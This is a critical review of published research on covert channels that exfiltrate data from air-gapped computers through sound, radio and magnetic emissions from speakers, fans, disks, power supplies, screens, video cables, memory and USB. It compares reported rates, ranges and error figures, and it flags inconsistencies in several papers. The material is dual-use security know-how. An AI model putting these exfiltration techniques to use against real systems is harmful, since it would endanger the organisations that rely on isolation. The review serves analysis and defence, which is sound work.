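On Android and iOS, an app needs the user's permission to use the microphone, and the phone shows when an app is recording. Guri (2022), in *GAIROSCOPE*, avoided these restrictions by receiving sound through the gyroscope, the sensor that measures how fast a phone is turning. The sensor contains a microscopic structure that vibrates constantly. Sound at one of its resonance frequencies disturbs the vibration, and the sensor then reports rotation even when the phone is still. Guri's laptop sent bits by switching between two such tones, and an app recovered them from the false readings. Apps can read the gyroscope with few restrictions, and so can web pages in some browsers.

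The tones have to match the frequency to which the phone responds. The three models in the test responded at about 19.1, 19.6 and 20.1 kHz, in bands no more than a few hundred hertz wide, so an attacker would need to know which phone will be near the computer, or try several frequencies. The sensor also reacts slowly. Guri sent 8 bit/s at distances up to 1 metre and 1.4 bit/s beyond that. Each 17-bit frame carries 12 bits of data, so a 256-bit key would take more than four minutes at the lower rate.

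Range depended heavily on the room. In a laboratory 4 metres wide, a Samsung Galaxy S9 received without errors at 2 metres, the greatest distance in that test, while a Galaxy S10 and a OnePlus 7 were error-free only up to 1 metre. (Guri writes that the S10 had the longer range, but the S9 has lower error rates and higher signal-to-noise ratios in the paper's tables.) The paper's maximum of 8 metres comes from a room only 2 metres wide, where the sound could not spread as much. The S9 worked there at every distance. The S10 worked at 5 and 8 metres, but more than 20% of its bits were wrong at 3, 6 and 7 metres. The OnePlus 7 failed beyond 2 metres.

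Guri also repeated the test with up to 32 tones instead of two, and the results are hard to reconcile with the earlier ones. Guri reports no errors up to 6 metres for the S10 and the OnePlus 7, the two phones that had done worse before, even though more tones should make errors more likely. The tones also lay between 19,000 and 19,105 Hz, about a kilohertz below the band in which the OnePlus 7 had responded. Guri doesn't explain the discrepancy, and the result is weak evidence until somebody repeats it.

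### A smartwatch as the receiver

In the smartwatch experiments of 2025, Guri went back to a microphone, this time on the wrist. The transmitters were a laptop, a loudspeaker with its own amplifier (an active speaker) and one without (a passive speaker). Guri sent data at 5, 20 and 50 bit/s over 1 to 9 metres. Separate tests showed that the angle of the watch affects the signal considerably, while typing on a mechanical keyboard hardly interferes, because most of its noise is at lower frequencies. With the laptop as transmitter, the watch received the following shares of wrong bits:

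| Distance | 5 bit/s | 20 bit/s | 50 bit/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 0% | 0% | 8.3% |
| 2 m | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 m | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 4 m | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 5 m | 0% | 4.1% | 4.1% |
| 6 m | 0% | 0% | 12.5% |
| 7 m | 0% | 4.1% | 0% |
| 8 m | 0% | 4.1% | 100% |
| 9 m | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Apart from rounding, all of these values and the passive speaker's error rates are multiples of 1/24, or 4.17%. This suggests that each entry is based on about 24 transmitted bits, perhaps a single message of 16 data bits with an 8-bit checksum. A result of 4.1% would then mean one wrong bit, and 12.5% would mean three.

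With so few bits, an entry of 0% is weak evidence of a low error rate. If the true error rate were 12%, a run of 24 bits would still arrive without an error about one time in twenty. The 5 bit/s column is stronger evidence because it totals about 216 bits without an error. By the same reasoning, the true error rate could still be as high as 1.4%, and at that rate a 256-bit key would arrive intact only about 3% of the time without error correction.

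The total failure at 8 metres is also odd. Even guessing gets about half the bits right, so an error rate of 100% probably means that the watch never found the message. Weak sound cannot be the reason, because the signal-to-noise ratio was 30 dB, higher than at 7 or 9 metres, where every bit arrived correctly. The formula that Guri uses for this type of signal predicts fewer than one wrong bit in a thousand even at 10 dB. Echoes, a missed preamble or a software fault may have caused the errors, but background noise alone did not, so the table doesn't show a maximum range.

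At 50 bit/s, the passive speaker and the laptop have identical error rates at all nine distances, including the failure at 8 metres and the recovery at 9. Their signal-to-noise ratios differ, so one of the tables may contain a copying mistake. The paper's tables also show a higher signal-to-noise ratio for the laptop than for the active speaker at every distance and rate, although Guri concludes that active speakers give the strongest signal and are the most reliable choice over long distances. The active speaker's errors appear only in a chart, which shows almost none up to 8 metres and complete failure at 9.

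A watch can probably pick up slow near-ultrasonic messages from across a room, since phones and laptops can. The experiment doesn't provide enough evidence to establish a particular range or rank the three transmitters.

### The experiments compared

The basic link between ordinary laptops is well established. Groups in Germany and Canada demonstrated it with different hardware and signals, and Tabak and colleagues used the same frequency band to build a much faster laptop link for exchanging PINs. Phones can both send and receive. Guri and colleagues report that Luke Deshotels transmitted data between smartphones up to 30 metres apart. The evidence for reversed headphones, gyroscopes and watches comes from Guri's group alone, and the evidence for the motherboard speaker comes from one small study.

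Published comparisons tend to drop the conditions. In the *SPECTER* paper, for example, Choi and colleagues list *MOSQUITO* at 10–166 bit/s and their own *CASPER* at up to 20 bit/s, without distances or error rates. With those added, the main results are:

| Sender | Receiver | Distance | Rate | Wrong bits | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop, about 18.6 kHz | Laptop | 19.7 m | 20 bit/s | None observed | Hanspach and Goetz |
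| Laptop, about 21 kHz | Laptop | 8.2 m | 20 bit/s | None observed | Hanspach and Goetz |
| Laptop, 20–20.5 kHz | Six computers | Up to 3.9 m | 140 bit/s | Up to 10% | Carrara |
| Laptop, 20–20.5 kHz | Laptop | 11 m | 230 bit/s | Under 2% | Carrara |
| Laptop, audible sound | Six computers | Up to 3.9 m | 6,700 bit/s | Up to 19% | Carrara |
| Loudspeaker | Loudspeaker used as microphone | 3 m | 166 bit/s | About 1% | Guri and colleagues |
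| Loudspeaker | Loudspeaker used as microphone | 4–9 m | 10 bit/s | About 1% | Guri and colleagues |
| Motherboard speaker | Phone | 1.5 m | 10 bit/s | None, in a very small test | Choi and colleagues |
| Laptop | Phone's gyroscope | Up to 1 m | 8 bit/s | None | Guri |
| Laptop | Phone's gyroscope, narrow room | 8 m | 1.4 bit/s | None with two phones, over 20% with the third | Guri |
| Laptop | Smartwatch | 9 m | 5 bit/s | None in about 24 bits | Guri |

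## Can a computer without a loudspeaker still signal by sound?

Every sender in those experiments had a loudspeaker of some kind, so the obvious defence is an audio gap, in which an organisation removes or disables the loudspeakers and microphones on an isolated computer. It may also switch off the audio chip, in case somebody later plugs in a loudspeaker. A computer normally makes sound by sending a varying voltage to a loudspeaker, which moves the air, so malware on a computer without one has nothing to play its tones on.

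*Fansmitter* (Guri, Solewicz and colleagues, 2016) describes removing loudspeakers as best practice and acknowledges that this stops the acoustic channels known until then. It is unclear how many sites follow the practice. *PIXHELL Attack* (Guri, 2024) cites a page on a Colorado notary's blog as evidence that secure networks ban audio hardware.

Removing a computer's loudspeaker does not silence it. Its fans hum, its disks click and its power supply whines, and software can alter some of these noises by changing what the computer is doing. Since 2016, researchers have used several of them to send data.

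### Moving parts

A fan's blades push the air in pulses as they pass the fixed parts around them. The pulses produce a tone, whose frequency in hertz is

f = n × R / 60

where n is the number of blades and R the number of revolutions per minute. A fan with seven blades produces about 117 Hz at 1,000 revolutions per minute and 187 Hz at 1,600. It also gets louder quickly as it speeds up. The sound power grows with roughly the fifth power of the speed, so doubling the speed adds about 15 dB. The motherboard normally adjusts the processor and case fans to the temperature, but on most modern machines software can override it. Malware can therefore switch between two speeds to produce one pitch for 0 and another for 1.

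The method is slow because a fan takes several seconds to change speed. In *Fansmitter*'s fastest test, a Dell desktop sent eight bits to a phone one metre away in 32 seconds, or 15 bits a minute. At four and eight metres the rate was about 10 bits a minute. (The caption of the longest test gives eight metres, but the text next to it gives four.) A quarter of each message frame is overhead, so a 256-bit key would take 23 minutes at the higher rate and 35 at the lower. The tests took place in a working laboratory with seven workstations and the air conditioning on, so the room was not especially quiet. But each test message was just eight alternating bits, and the paper gives no error rates.

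People can easily hear a fan's tone, which lies between about 100 and 600 Hz. Small changes in speed are less noticeable when the fan runs slowly, but the test at the lowest speeds sent only 3 bits a minute. The fastest and longest tests both ran the fan above 4,000 revolutions per minute, where Guri and colleagues acknowledge that users notice the noise.

The same team next used the hard disk, in *DiskFiltration* (Guri, Solewicz and colleagues, 2016). A hard disk stores data on spinning magnetic platters, and an arm moves the read and write heads across them. The spinning produces a steady hum that software cannot change, at 120 Hz for a typical desktop drive. The arm also makes a noise whenever it moves, and any program can move it by reading data from different places on the disk. *DiskFiltration* used a burst of arm movements for a 1 and a pause for a 0. The receiver used only a narrow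 band of sound just above 2 kHz. In one close-up recording, the signal was 12 dB above the noise in that band, compared with 1.5 dB across all frequencies.

The paper's headline result, 180 bits a minute at up to two metres, combines the speed from one finding with the distance from another. Guri and colleagues report almost error-free reception at about a third of a second per bit "in quiet places", without stating the distance. In their laboratory recordings, each bit lasted much longer. One drive sent about 40 bits a minute to a phone two metres away, and the other five sent 12 to 20 bits a minute over a metre or less. Every message was the same six bits, 101010. At 40 bits a minute, a 256-bit key would take about eight minutes. The sound was barely audible at one metre and resembled ordinary disk activity. Other programs that use the disk can interrupt the signal, but usually only briefly.

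*InkFiltration* (De Gortari Briseno, Singh and Srivastava, 2022), from the University of California, Los Angeles, describes a similar channel in printers. Malware adds shapes to each document in a colour too pale for readers to notice. The shapes change when the printer's rollers advance the paper, which makes a sharp noise each time. In tests on seven inkjet printers, the method sent about 0.5 bit/s at up to four metres with fewer than 5% of the bits wrong, although one printer's design seemed to resist it. The attacker needs to know roughly which printer the office has, and the malware can transmit only when somebody prints. The result is valuable mainly because it comes from outside Guri's group, which did most of the work on computers without loudspeakers.

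### Electronics that vibrate

Some components make noise even though they have no parts designed to move. Current in a coil creates magnetic forces that pull on the windings. Ceramic capacitors change shape very slightly as the voltage across them changes, which shakes the circuit board. An eavesdropper can reconstruct an RSA key from the faint noise that such vibrations make.

A computer's power supply switches current on and off at least 20,000 times a second, so most of its noise is too high-pitched to hear. In *POWER-SUPPLaY*, Guri (2020) produced lower tones by making the processor alternate between hard work and idleness. A busy processor draws more power, so the load on the power supply rises and falls at the chosen rate, making its coils and capacitors vibrate at the same rate. Guri controlled the pitch well enough to play part of "Happy Birthday". In the *SPECTER* paper, Choi and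 colleagues distinguish covert channels that vary the computer's workload, as this one does, from those that control a peripheral directly. Varying the workload takes no special privileges, since every program uses the processor.

These tests are better evidence than those with fans and disks, because Guri sent random bits, counted the errors and ran each test three times. The main results are:

| Transmitter | Distance | Rate | Wrong bits |
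|---|---|---|---|
| Standard desktop | 0.6 m | 60 bit/s | 0% |
| Standard desktop | 2.4 m | 10 bit/s | 5% |
| Small desktop | 1 m | 50 bit/s | 10% |
| Small desktop | 2.2 m | 20 bit/s | 5% |
| Raspberry Pi (a single-board computer) | 1 m | 40 bit/s | 3% |
| Another desktop | 6 m | 5 bit/s | 1.2% |

The paper's abstract gives a rate of 50 bit/s and a distance of five metres, while its conclusion gives the same rate and 2.5 metres. The measurements support neither combination, because 50 bit/s worked only up to one metre. The six-metre result comes from a computer that is not on the paper's list of test machines.

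The choice of computers also favoured the method. Guri first recorded six machines from 20 centimetres away, then continued with three that gave strong signals. The later tests left out the only server, which had the weakest signal, at 10 to 20 dB above the noise. Two of the desktops reached 30 to 35 dB.

Several of the machines produced near-ultrasound that the phone could pick up, but only at close range. At four, five and six metres, the highest frequencies the phone picked up were 14, 12 and 9 kHz respectively. Most adults can hear those pitches, so over longer distances the channel stays secret only if the sound is too faint to notice.

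Computer screens contain coils and capacitors as well. A screen redraws its picture row by row, usually 60 times a second, and bright rows take more power than dark ones. Horizontal stripes therefore make the power demand rise and fall regularly. On a screen with 1,050 rows, a black-and-white pattern that repeats every 16 rows should produce a tone at

1,050 / 16 × 60 ≈ 3,938 Hz

Genkin, Pattani and colleagues recorded this tone in *Synesthesia* (2018). To check that it was sound and not radio interference in the microphone's electronics, they covered the microphone with thick cloth, which severely weakened the signal. When they moved the microphone further away, the signal's delay increased by the amount expected at the speed of sound. All 31 screens in the study, from six manufacturers, made noises that depended on the picture. The researchers took one monitor apart and traced the noise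 to its power supply board.

Genkin and colleagues used the noise as a side channel to find out what was on the screen. They trained a neural network on recordings of one screen, and it could tell with about 91% accuracy which of 97 websites that screen was showing. This worked with a phone near the screen and with a parabolic microphone ten metres away, although at ten metres about one recording in six was too noisy to process. In a separate test with 25 websites, accuracy averaged only 28% when they trained the network on one screen and tested it on another of the same model. Training on several screens raised the accuracy considerably. An audio gap does not prevent this attack, because the noise comes from an ordinary monitor.

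*PIXHELL Attack* turns the same effect into a covert channel by having malware display different stripes for 0 and 1. Guri sent data at 5, 10 and 20 bit/s from three monitors and a television. At two metres, the signal was 13 to 27 dB above the noise. That should be enough for such a slow transmission, but the paper reports no error rates. The readings are also erratic. At 5 bit/s, one monitor gave a stronger signal at 2.5 metres than right next to the receiving phone, and another was 11 dB weaker at half a metre than at one metre. Reflections or the phone's position may have mattered as much as distance. *PIXHELL*, a follow-up by Guri (2025), reports nearly the same readings from the same four screens, so it adds little independent evidence.

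This channel is also easy to notice, because the stripes fill the screen. Darkening them until the screen looked almost black cut the signal from 33–37 dB above the noise to 4–6 dB, so an attacker would probably have to wait until nobody was looking. Dark Reading's *Air-Gapped Networks Vulnerable to Acoustic Attack via LCD Screens* describes the sound as inaudible, but Guri calls it "weak yet audible", and much of the usable range lies below 15 kHz.

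### The methods compared

With all rates converted to bits per second, the methods compare as follows:

| Source of the sound | Can people notice it? | Longest test | Highest rate | Hardware needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fan | Yes, especially at high speed | 8 m at 0.17 bit/s | 0.25 bit/s at 1 m | A fan whose speed software can set |
| Hard disk | Barely; resembles normal activity | 2 m at about 0.7 bit/s | 3 bit/s in a quiet place, distance not stated | A drive with a moving arm |
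| Inkjet printer | Yes, but people expect the noise | 4 m at about 0.5 bit/s | About 0.5 bit/s | A suitable printer and documents to print |
| Power supply | Audible pitch at longer range, but faint | 6 m at 5 bit/s | 60 bit/s at 0.6 m without errors | A power supply that whines clearly |
| Screen | Faint sound, visible pattern | 2.5 m at 20 bit/s, errors not measured | 20 bit/s | A screen that nobody is watching |

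The power supply is the most serious of these channels for an ordinary desktop computer. It has the highest error-free data rate, shows nothing on the screen and uses a part the computer cannot run without. Fan noise may carry further, but it transmits data at a thirtieth of the rate.

All five methods are much weaker than a loudspeaker. Laptops with loudspeakers sent 20 bit/s over nearly 20 metres and 140 bit/s across an office at inaudible frequencies. An audio gap therefore limits the rate of the leak, in Lampson's terms, but doesn't stop it.

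### Solid-state drives and server rooms

The hard disk method has become the most dated. In 2015, manufacturers sold 416 million hard disks and 154 million solid-state drives, according to Guri and colleagues. Solid-state drives have since become the usual choice in new PCs, and they are virtually silent because they keep data in memory chips and have no arm. The method still has possible targets, since hard disks remain common in bulk storage and older industrial computers, and hybrid drives, which combine the two technologies, also have an arm.

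Fans are still common, and *GPU-FAN* (2022) applies the same idea to the fans on graphics cards. But a room full of servers has many other fans, often running at similar speeds, and a receiver cannot filter out noise at the same pitch as the signal. If a hundred such fans are equally loud at the receiver, their combined noise is 20 dB louder than one fan. To compensate, the receiver would have to listen to each bit for about a hundred times as long. That would cut the rate from 15 bits a minute to 9 bits an hour, so sending a 256-bit key would take more than a day. This is a rough calculation, because none of these papers tested a fan signal in a server room.

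Higher pitches would avoid much of the fan noise, but the evidence for servers is also poor at those pitches. The only server in *POWER-SUPPLaY* gave a weak signal at 20 centimetres, and many servers have no screen of their own. Guri's claim that the power supply method works with servers therefore depends on that one machine, which was not used in the data tests.

### Why removing parts does not prove silence

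An organisation that creates an audio gap by removing parts can easily overlook some, such as the motherboard speaker used in *CASPER*. Fans, power supplies and screens are harder to remove because most desktop computers need them. A site could install a quieter power supply, but it would have to record the machine under different workloads to find out how much sound remains. Different models of the same part may also behave differently, as the six computers in *POWER-SUPPLaY* did.

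The experiments show that a computer without a loudspeaker can signal by sound. They are much less useful for estimating the danger at a particular site, because they mostly used ordinary desktop equipment, receivers a few metres away and very short messages. Andrew Ginter of the security company Waterfall Security Solutions told Dark Reading that greater distance and closed doors make such channels harder to exploit. According to the article, a physical air gap is enough for the overwhelming majority of organisations, and the few sites that have to worry about covert channels have already designed their air gaps to account for them.

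## How can a computer without a radio emit radio signals that carry data?

Air-gapped computers usually have their Wi-Fi and Bluetooth hardware disabled or removed, according to *COVID-bit* (Guri, 2022). The remaining cables and circuits still give off radio waves, because they carry currents that change up to billions of times a second, and every changing current radiates. Engineers normally regard this radiation as interference and try to keep it low. Malware can turn it into a signal by controlling when and how fast the currents change.

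### Wires as antennas

A steady current in a wire produces a steady magnetic field that stays near the wire. When the current changes, so does the magnetic field. A changing magnetic field produces an electric field, and a changing electric field produces a magnetic one, so the disturbance travels outwards as a wave. A radio transmitter uses an antenna to produce these waves deliberately, but a computer's cables and the metal traces on its circuit boards also produce them by accident.

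How well a wire radiates depends largely on its length compared with the wavelength:

λ = c / f

where c is the speed of light, about 300 million metres per second, and f is the frequency. At 150 MHz the wavelength is 2 metres, so a video cable 1.5 metres long can be a passable antenna. At 60 kHz the wavelength is 5 kilometres, and every part of a computer is far too short to radiate efficiently.

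Digital signals also produce frequencies above their own switching rate, because they jump between two voltages instead of rising and falling smoothly. An ideal signal of this kind is a square wave, which is a sum of smooth waves:

square wave = (4/π) × [sin(2πft) + ⅓ sin(2π × 3ft) + ⅕ sin(2π × 5ft) + …]

The components at multiples of f are called harmonics. An ideal square wave has only odd harmonics, but real signals are less regular and have even ones too. A cable that switches at 148.5 MHz therefore also emits at 297 MHz and at higher multiples, and ordinary radio equipment can receive some of these frequencies.

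The malware can encode bits in the same ways it does with sound, for example by switching the emission on and off or alternating between two frequencies.

### From reading screens to sending through them

Governments worried about these emissions long before anybody used them for covert channels. The US National Security Agency and NATO set limits, known as TEMPEST, on the radiation that equipment could give off. In 1985 the Dutch engineer Wim van Eck showed publicly that an eavesdropper could reconstruct the picture on a screen from its radio emissions. The electronics draw the picture row by row, so the emissions vary in the same order as the pixels, and a receiver that keeps time with the rows can rebuild the picture.

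Van Eck's attack used a side channel, because it relied on signals that a screen emits in normal use. In *Soft Tempest* (1998), Markus Kuhn and Ross Anderson turned these emissions into a covert channel by having software choose the picture. A pattern of black and white can make the voltage in the video electronics rise and fall at a particular rate, and the equipment then emits radio waves at that frequency. In 2001 the programmer Erik Thiele released Tempest for Eliza, which displays patterns that make a nearby AM radio play music.

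### Video cables

A full-HD screen shows 1,920 × 1,080 pixels, but the cable also carries invisible ones that mark the ends of rows and pictures. In total it carries 2,200 pixels in each of 1,125 rows, 60 times a second:

2,200 × 1,125 × 60 = 148.5 million pixels per second

This is why such a cable emits at 148.5 MHz. Any program that can draw on the screen affects what the cable carries, and therefore what it emits.

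*AirHopper* (Guri, Kedma and colleagues, 2014) used a video cable to send data to a mobile phone with an FM radio receiver. The malware displayed patterns that made the cable emit a signal in the FM band. The signal carried audio tones that encoded the data, much as a modem's tones do on a telephone line. The phone received 13 to 60 bytes per second (104 to 480 bit/s) at distances of 1 to 7 metres. At those rates, a 256-bit key takes between half a second and two and a half seconds to send. The attacker doesn't have to bring any special equipment, but the phone needs a working FM receiver, which many current models lack.

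In a later attack, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2025, *TEMPEST-LoRa*) made a video cable emit signals that ordinary LoRa receivers accepted as valid messages. LoRa, short for "long range", is a radio standard for sensors, trackers and industrial equipment that send small amounts of data, and receivers may already be nearby. The researchers used harmonics to reach the LoRa bands at 433 and 915 MHz.

LoRa is a spread-spectrum method in which each symbol is a chirp, a tone that sweeps across the whole band. The chirp's starting frequency encodes the data. In the fastest setting that Sun and colleagues tested, a chirp has 64 possible starting frequencies, so it carries six bits, and it lasts about an eighth of a millisecond. In the longest-range setting, it has 512 starting frequencies, carries nine bits and lasts about 4 milliseconds. The receiver collects energy from each chirp for 32 times as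 long, so it can detect a weaker signal.

The paper's two headline figures, 21.6 kbit/s and 87.5 metres, come from these two different settings. The fast setting delivered 21 kbit/s across a 40-metre office and worked outdoors up to 53 metres. The 87.5 metres applies to the slower setting, which has a nominal rate of 1,160 bit/s. This was the farthest point at which the receiver decoded any messages correctly, with only 24 bits of data in each message, which is a generous definition of range.

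The pause between pictures also limits message length, because the cable carries no picture content during that time. In the fast setting, messages of up to 360 bits always arrived at 20 metres, but messages of 400 bits never did, because they did not fit into one picture. In the slow setting, 93% of the 24-bit messages arrived, and the share fell sharply above 40 bits. A 256-bit key therefore fits into one fast message but needs about seven slow ones.

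Receivers also picked up the signal through concrete walls, at 15 metres through an outside wall 30 centimetres thick and at 10 metres through two inside walls. Sun and colleagues used a software-defined radio and a specially designed signal to extend the outdoor range to between 112 and 132 metres, at 180 bit/s. All the video cables they tried emitted usable signals despite having metal shielding.

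An attacker who used somebody else's LoRa equipment would not have to place a receiver near the target. The equipment would have to be within range, use matching settings and forward the message to where the attacker can collect it. In the distance tests, the researchers set the receivers to match the signal.

### TrojPix and the 8.1 Mbit/s result

The highest published rate among these channels is a peak of 8.1 Mbit/s, reported in *TrojPix*, a paper for the 2026 USENIX Security conference by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues at Shandong University in China. That is 27 times the previous record of 300 kbit/s and about 2,000 times the rate of the fastest near-ultrasonic link between laptops. *TrojPix* also reports a maximum distance of 208 metres.

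The method makes very small changes to an ordinary picture. Digital video cables such as HDMI carry each pixel as red, green and blue brightness values, each on a scale of 256 steps. The electronics translate every value into a ten-bit pattern before sending it. Neighbouring values can have quite different patterns, and how often the voltage flips within a pattern affects the strength of the radio emission. A one-step change in blue, which people can hardly see, was detectable in the radio signal.

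The malware divides each row of pixels into short blocks, altering a block slightly to send a 1 and leaving it unchanged to send a 0. The receiver measures the strength of the emission block by block. For longer distances, the malware can make a block brighter in one row and darker in the next, so that the changes cancel out to a viewer's eye but the receiver can still detect them. Fifty volunteers compared the screen before and after the malware started, and none reported a difference. In another mode, the screen shows black as if it were off while the cable keeps sending. The malware doesn't need administrator rights.

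The rate is so high because a video cable carries 124 million visible pixels per second at full HD. At 8.1 Mbit/s, the malware can use about 15 pixels for each bit. The receiver limited the rate. The maximum was 1.8 Mbit/s when the receiver took 5 million samples per second, and it rose to 3.8, 5.9 and 8.1 Mbit/s at 10, 15 and 20 million samples per second.

The headline rate and distance come from separate experiments:

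| Test | Distance | Rate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum rate | 20 m | 8.1 Mbit/s | About 0.8% of bits wrong before error correction |
| File transfer | 10 m | About 2 Mbit/s | 10 megabytes without an error |
| Long distance | 120 m | Not stated | About 9% of bits wrong before error correction |
| Maximum range, outdoors | 208 m | Not stated | One complete data packet |

The transmitter for the peak rate was a Dell U2417H monitor showing 1,920 × 1,080 pixels at 60 Hz. The receiver was a laboratory software-defined radio with a low-noise amplifier and a directional antenna, which picks up more signal from the direction it points. Zhang and colleagues give the error rate and the maximum data rate for each sampling rate, but do not explicitly say that they measured both in the same transmission.

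At an error rate of 0.8%, a 256-bit key would have only about a 13% chance of arriving intact. If the errors are random, Shannon's limit implies that correcting them would leave at most about 7.6 of the 8.1 Mbit/s. The file test is better evidence of what the channel can deliver. It sent 10 megabytes in 41.6 seconds with every character correct, at half the distance and a quarter of the peak rate. That is still far more than any other channel described here has delivered.

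At 20 metres, 15 cables and 12 displays from various manufacturers all had error rates of around 1%, and error correction removed the errors in every case, so the result doesn't depend on one unusually leaky cable. At 10 metres, a concrete wall 30 centimetres thick raised the average error rate from 0.04% to 0.86%. Three other monitors running within half a metre of the transmitting one raised it from 0.8% to 1.2% at 20 metres. The experiment did not reproduce the dozens of monitors that an office floor can have.

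The 208-metre result is much weaker evidence. Receiving one packet shows that some data can arrive at that distance, but not how quickly or how often. To match the speed of the 20-metre test, an attacker would have to put a radio, an amplifier and a well-aimed antenna within 20 metres of the screen, for instance in a neighbouring office.

### Memory

A computer's working memory is another source of radio waves. The processor exchanges data with the memory chips over a set of parallel wires called the memory bus. When a program reads or writes a lot of data, the voltages on these wires switch rapidly, and the wires emit radio waves at frequencies related to the memory's clock. The malware can send a 1 by keeping the memory busy and a 0 by pausing. Every program uses memory, so the malware needs no special rights to do this.

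GSMem, which Guri's group presented in 2015, sent signals from the memory bus at mobile phone frequencies. The receiver was a nearby phone whose radio firmware the attacker had modified. Sun and colleagues list its data rate as 100 to 1,000 bit/s over 1 to 5.5 metres, while Zhang and colleagues list 1,000 bit/s at 1.5 metres. *AIR-FI* (2023) describes a similar channel that uses Wi-Fi frequencies and reaches Wi-Fi receivers several metres away at 16 bit/s. Sun and colleagues note that this receiver also needs modified firmware. With either method, the attacker doesn't have to bring a special radio into the building but does have to modify the firmware on a second device.

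In Guri (2024), in *RAMBO*, the receiver was a software-defined radio. Guri tested three desktop computers with the following results:

| Rate | Longest distance | Wrong bits at that distance |
|---|---|---|
| 100 bit/s | 7 m | 0% on all three |
| 200 bit/s | 4.5 m | 3% and 4% on two computers; no result for the third |
| 1,000 bit/s | 3 m | 2% to 4% |

At 1,000 bit/s there were no errors up to 2 metres. At 5,000 bit/s and above, the error rate was mostly above 5%. The average signal-to-noise ratio fell from 30 dB at 1 metre to 8 dB at 7 metres. Guri does not state how many bits the tests sent, so the 0% error rates are hard to interpret.

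The paper estimates that a 4,096-bit RSA key takes about four seconds to send at the fast rate. At 3 metres, the key would not arrive intact without error correction. Even at a 2% error rate, a 256-bit key would arrive intact less than once in a hundred attempts. Each block in the experiment had a single check bit, which can reveal some errors but cannot repair them. The slow rate is more useful because it could send a 256-bit key from across a room in under three seconds, plus some overhead.

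The signal also survived when the malware ran in a virtual machine, a simulated computer inside the real one. Fewer than 1% of the bits were wrong. But heavy memory use by other programs could interrupt the signal. Some computers also deliberately vary their clock frequency slightly, which spreads the emission over a wider band and makes it worse at carrying data.

The memory bus can transmit faster than 1,000 bit/s. According to a comparison by Sun and colleagues, BitJabber (2020), by Zhan, Zhang and Koutsoukos, switched among several frequencies and reached 100 to 300 kbit/s within 3 metres. In the same comparison, EMLoRa (2021) used long chirps like LoRa's and sent 1.25 to 14 bit/s over 40 to 137 metres. Both needed a software-defined radio as the receiver. The memory bus can therefore support a fast link across a desk or a very slow one to the outside of a building, depending on how the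 malware shapes the signal.

### USB

In *USBee*, Guri, Monitz and Elovici (2016) used the two data wires in a USB cable to transmit radio signals. USB represents a 0 by changing the voltage and a 1 by leaving it unchanged, so a long series of zeros makes the voltage flip on every clock tick. By choosing what data to write, the malware controls how often the voltage flips and can produce two radio frequencies, one for each bit value. The malware needs only an ordinary USB stick and permission to save a file on it.

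A $30 software-defined radio received the data at 20 to 80 bytes per second, or 160 to 640 bit/s. This settles the disagreement between the later papers, one of which gives 4,800 bit/s. Guri and colleagues call the range short but report no measured distance or error rate. The experiment therefore shows that an unmodified USB device can transmit, but not whether the signal would reach the next desk.

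*SPECTER*, recent work from Korea University, uses the power management of USB devices instead. In the radio test, Choi and colleagues recorded bursts near 5 MHz when the computer switched a mouse's state. A burst within a given interval meant 1 and no burst meant 0. The paper's published rates of 0.2 to 1 bit/s come from observing whether a phone was charging or whether a device such as a mouse had visibly stopped working, so they do not apply to radio.

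With the antenna touching the mouse's cable, the researchers correctly recovered a 6-bit message and a 48-bit message. They report no data rate for this test, but the program waited one second after each bit, so the rate must have been below 1 bit/s. The paper does not examine greater distances. This radio channel is a much smaller threat than the one in *USBee*.

### Power supplies

In *COVID-bit*, the malware varies the processor's workload, as Guri had done to make power supplies whine, but the receiver picks up an electromagnetic signal instead of sound. The power supply's circuits emit at frequencies between 0 and 60 kHz, and two of these frequencies represent 0 and 1.

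The receiver is an ordinary phone or laptop with a small antenna that costs about a dollar. Guri reports a maximum rate of 1,000 bit/s and a range of 2 metres or more, and suggests that a visitor could receive the signal from the other side of a wall. The program needs no administrator rights and also works in a virtual machine.

The range is short because the wavelength is long. At two metres, a tiny fraction of the 5-kilometre wavelength, the receiver detects the field around the power supply rather than a radio wave travelling freely. This field weakens much faster with distance than a radio wave does.

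### Magnetic fields and metal enclosures

Organisations can block radio signals with a Faraday cage, which is a metal enclosure. A radio wave that hits the metal drives currents in it, and these currents produce fields that largely cancel the wave on the far side. This effect is stronger the faster the wave's field changes.

A slowly changing magnetic field drives only weak currents in the metal and passes through almost unhindered. Engineers describe the difference by the skin depth, the thickness of metal that reduces a field to about 37% of its strength:

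δ = √(ρ / (π × f × μ))

where ρ is the metal's electrical resistivity, f the frequency and μ its magnetic permeability, a measure of how readily it carries a magnetic field. In copper, the skin depth is about 0.005 millimetres at 150 MHz and 21 millimetres at 10 Hz. A copper sheet 1 millimetre thick is therefore almost 200 skin depths thick for the signal from a video cable, but only a twentieth of a skin depth for a magnetic field that changes ten times a second. In practice, radio waves get out of such a cage through gaps and openings, while slow magnetic fields go straight through the walls.

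*ODINI* (2018) describes a covert channel that uses magnetic fields to get data out of computers inside Faraday cages. Malware varies the processor's workload, which changes the current it draws and thus the magnetic field around it. A magnetic sensor outside the cage picks up the changes. *MAGNETO*, from the same research group, uses the magnetometer in a nearby phone, which normally serves as the phone's compass.

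These channels are slow. In the comparison by Zhang and colleagues, *ODINI* reaches 40 bit/s at 1 metre, and Choi and colleagues report up to 5 bit/s for *MAGNETO*. The field passes through metal because its frequency is low, but a low frequency also leaves very little bandwidth. By the Shannon-Hartley formula, a band 20 Hz wide with a signal-to-noise ratio of 20 dB cannot carry more than 133 bit/s. Phones also limit the rate, because they typically read the magnetometer only about a hundred times a second.

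Distance is an even greater obstacle. The field of a small magnetic source falls roughly with the cube of the distance, so doubling the distance weakens it by 18 dB, compared with 6 dB for a radio wave that spreads freely. A signal 20 dB above the noise at 1 metre would be only 2 dB above it at 2 metres. Other magnetic channels that Zhang and colleagues list worked over 6 and 12 centimetres. At 5 bit/s, a 256-bit key takes less than a minute to send, so an attacker who can put a sensor right next to the cage might still obtain a password or a key.

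### Why the fastest radio channels outpace sound

The table shows the main radio and magnetic channels. Its figures for GSMem, BitJabber, *ODINI* and MAGNETO come from later papers' comparisons, which are not always reliable. For instance, Zhang and colleagues give *DiskFiltration* a range of 20 metres, ten times the distance in the original paper.

| Channel | Source of the signal | Receiver | Reported rate and distance | Figures from |
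|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AirHopper* | Video cable | Phone with FM radio | 104–480 bit/s at 1–7 m | Guri and colleagues |
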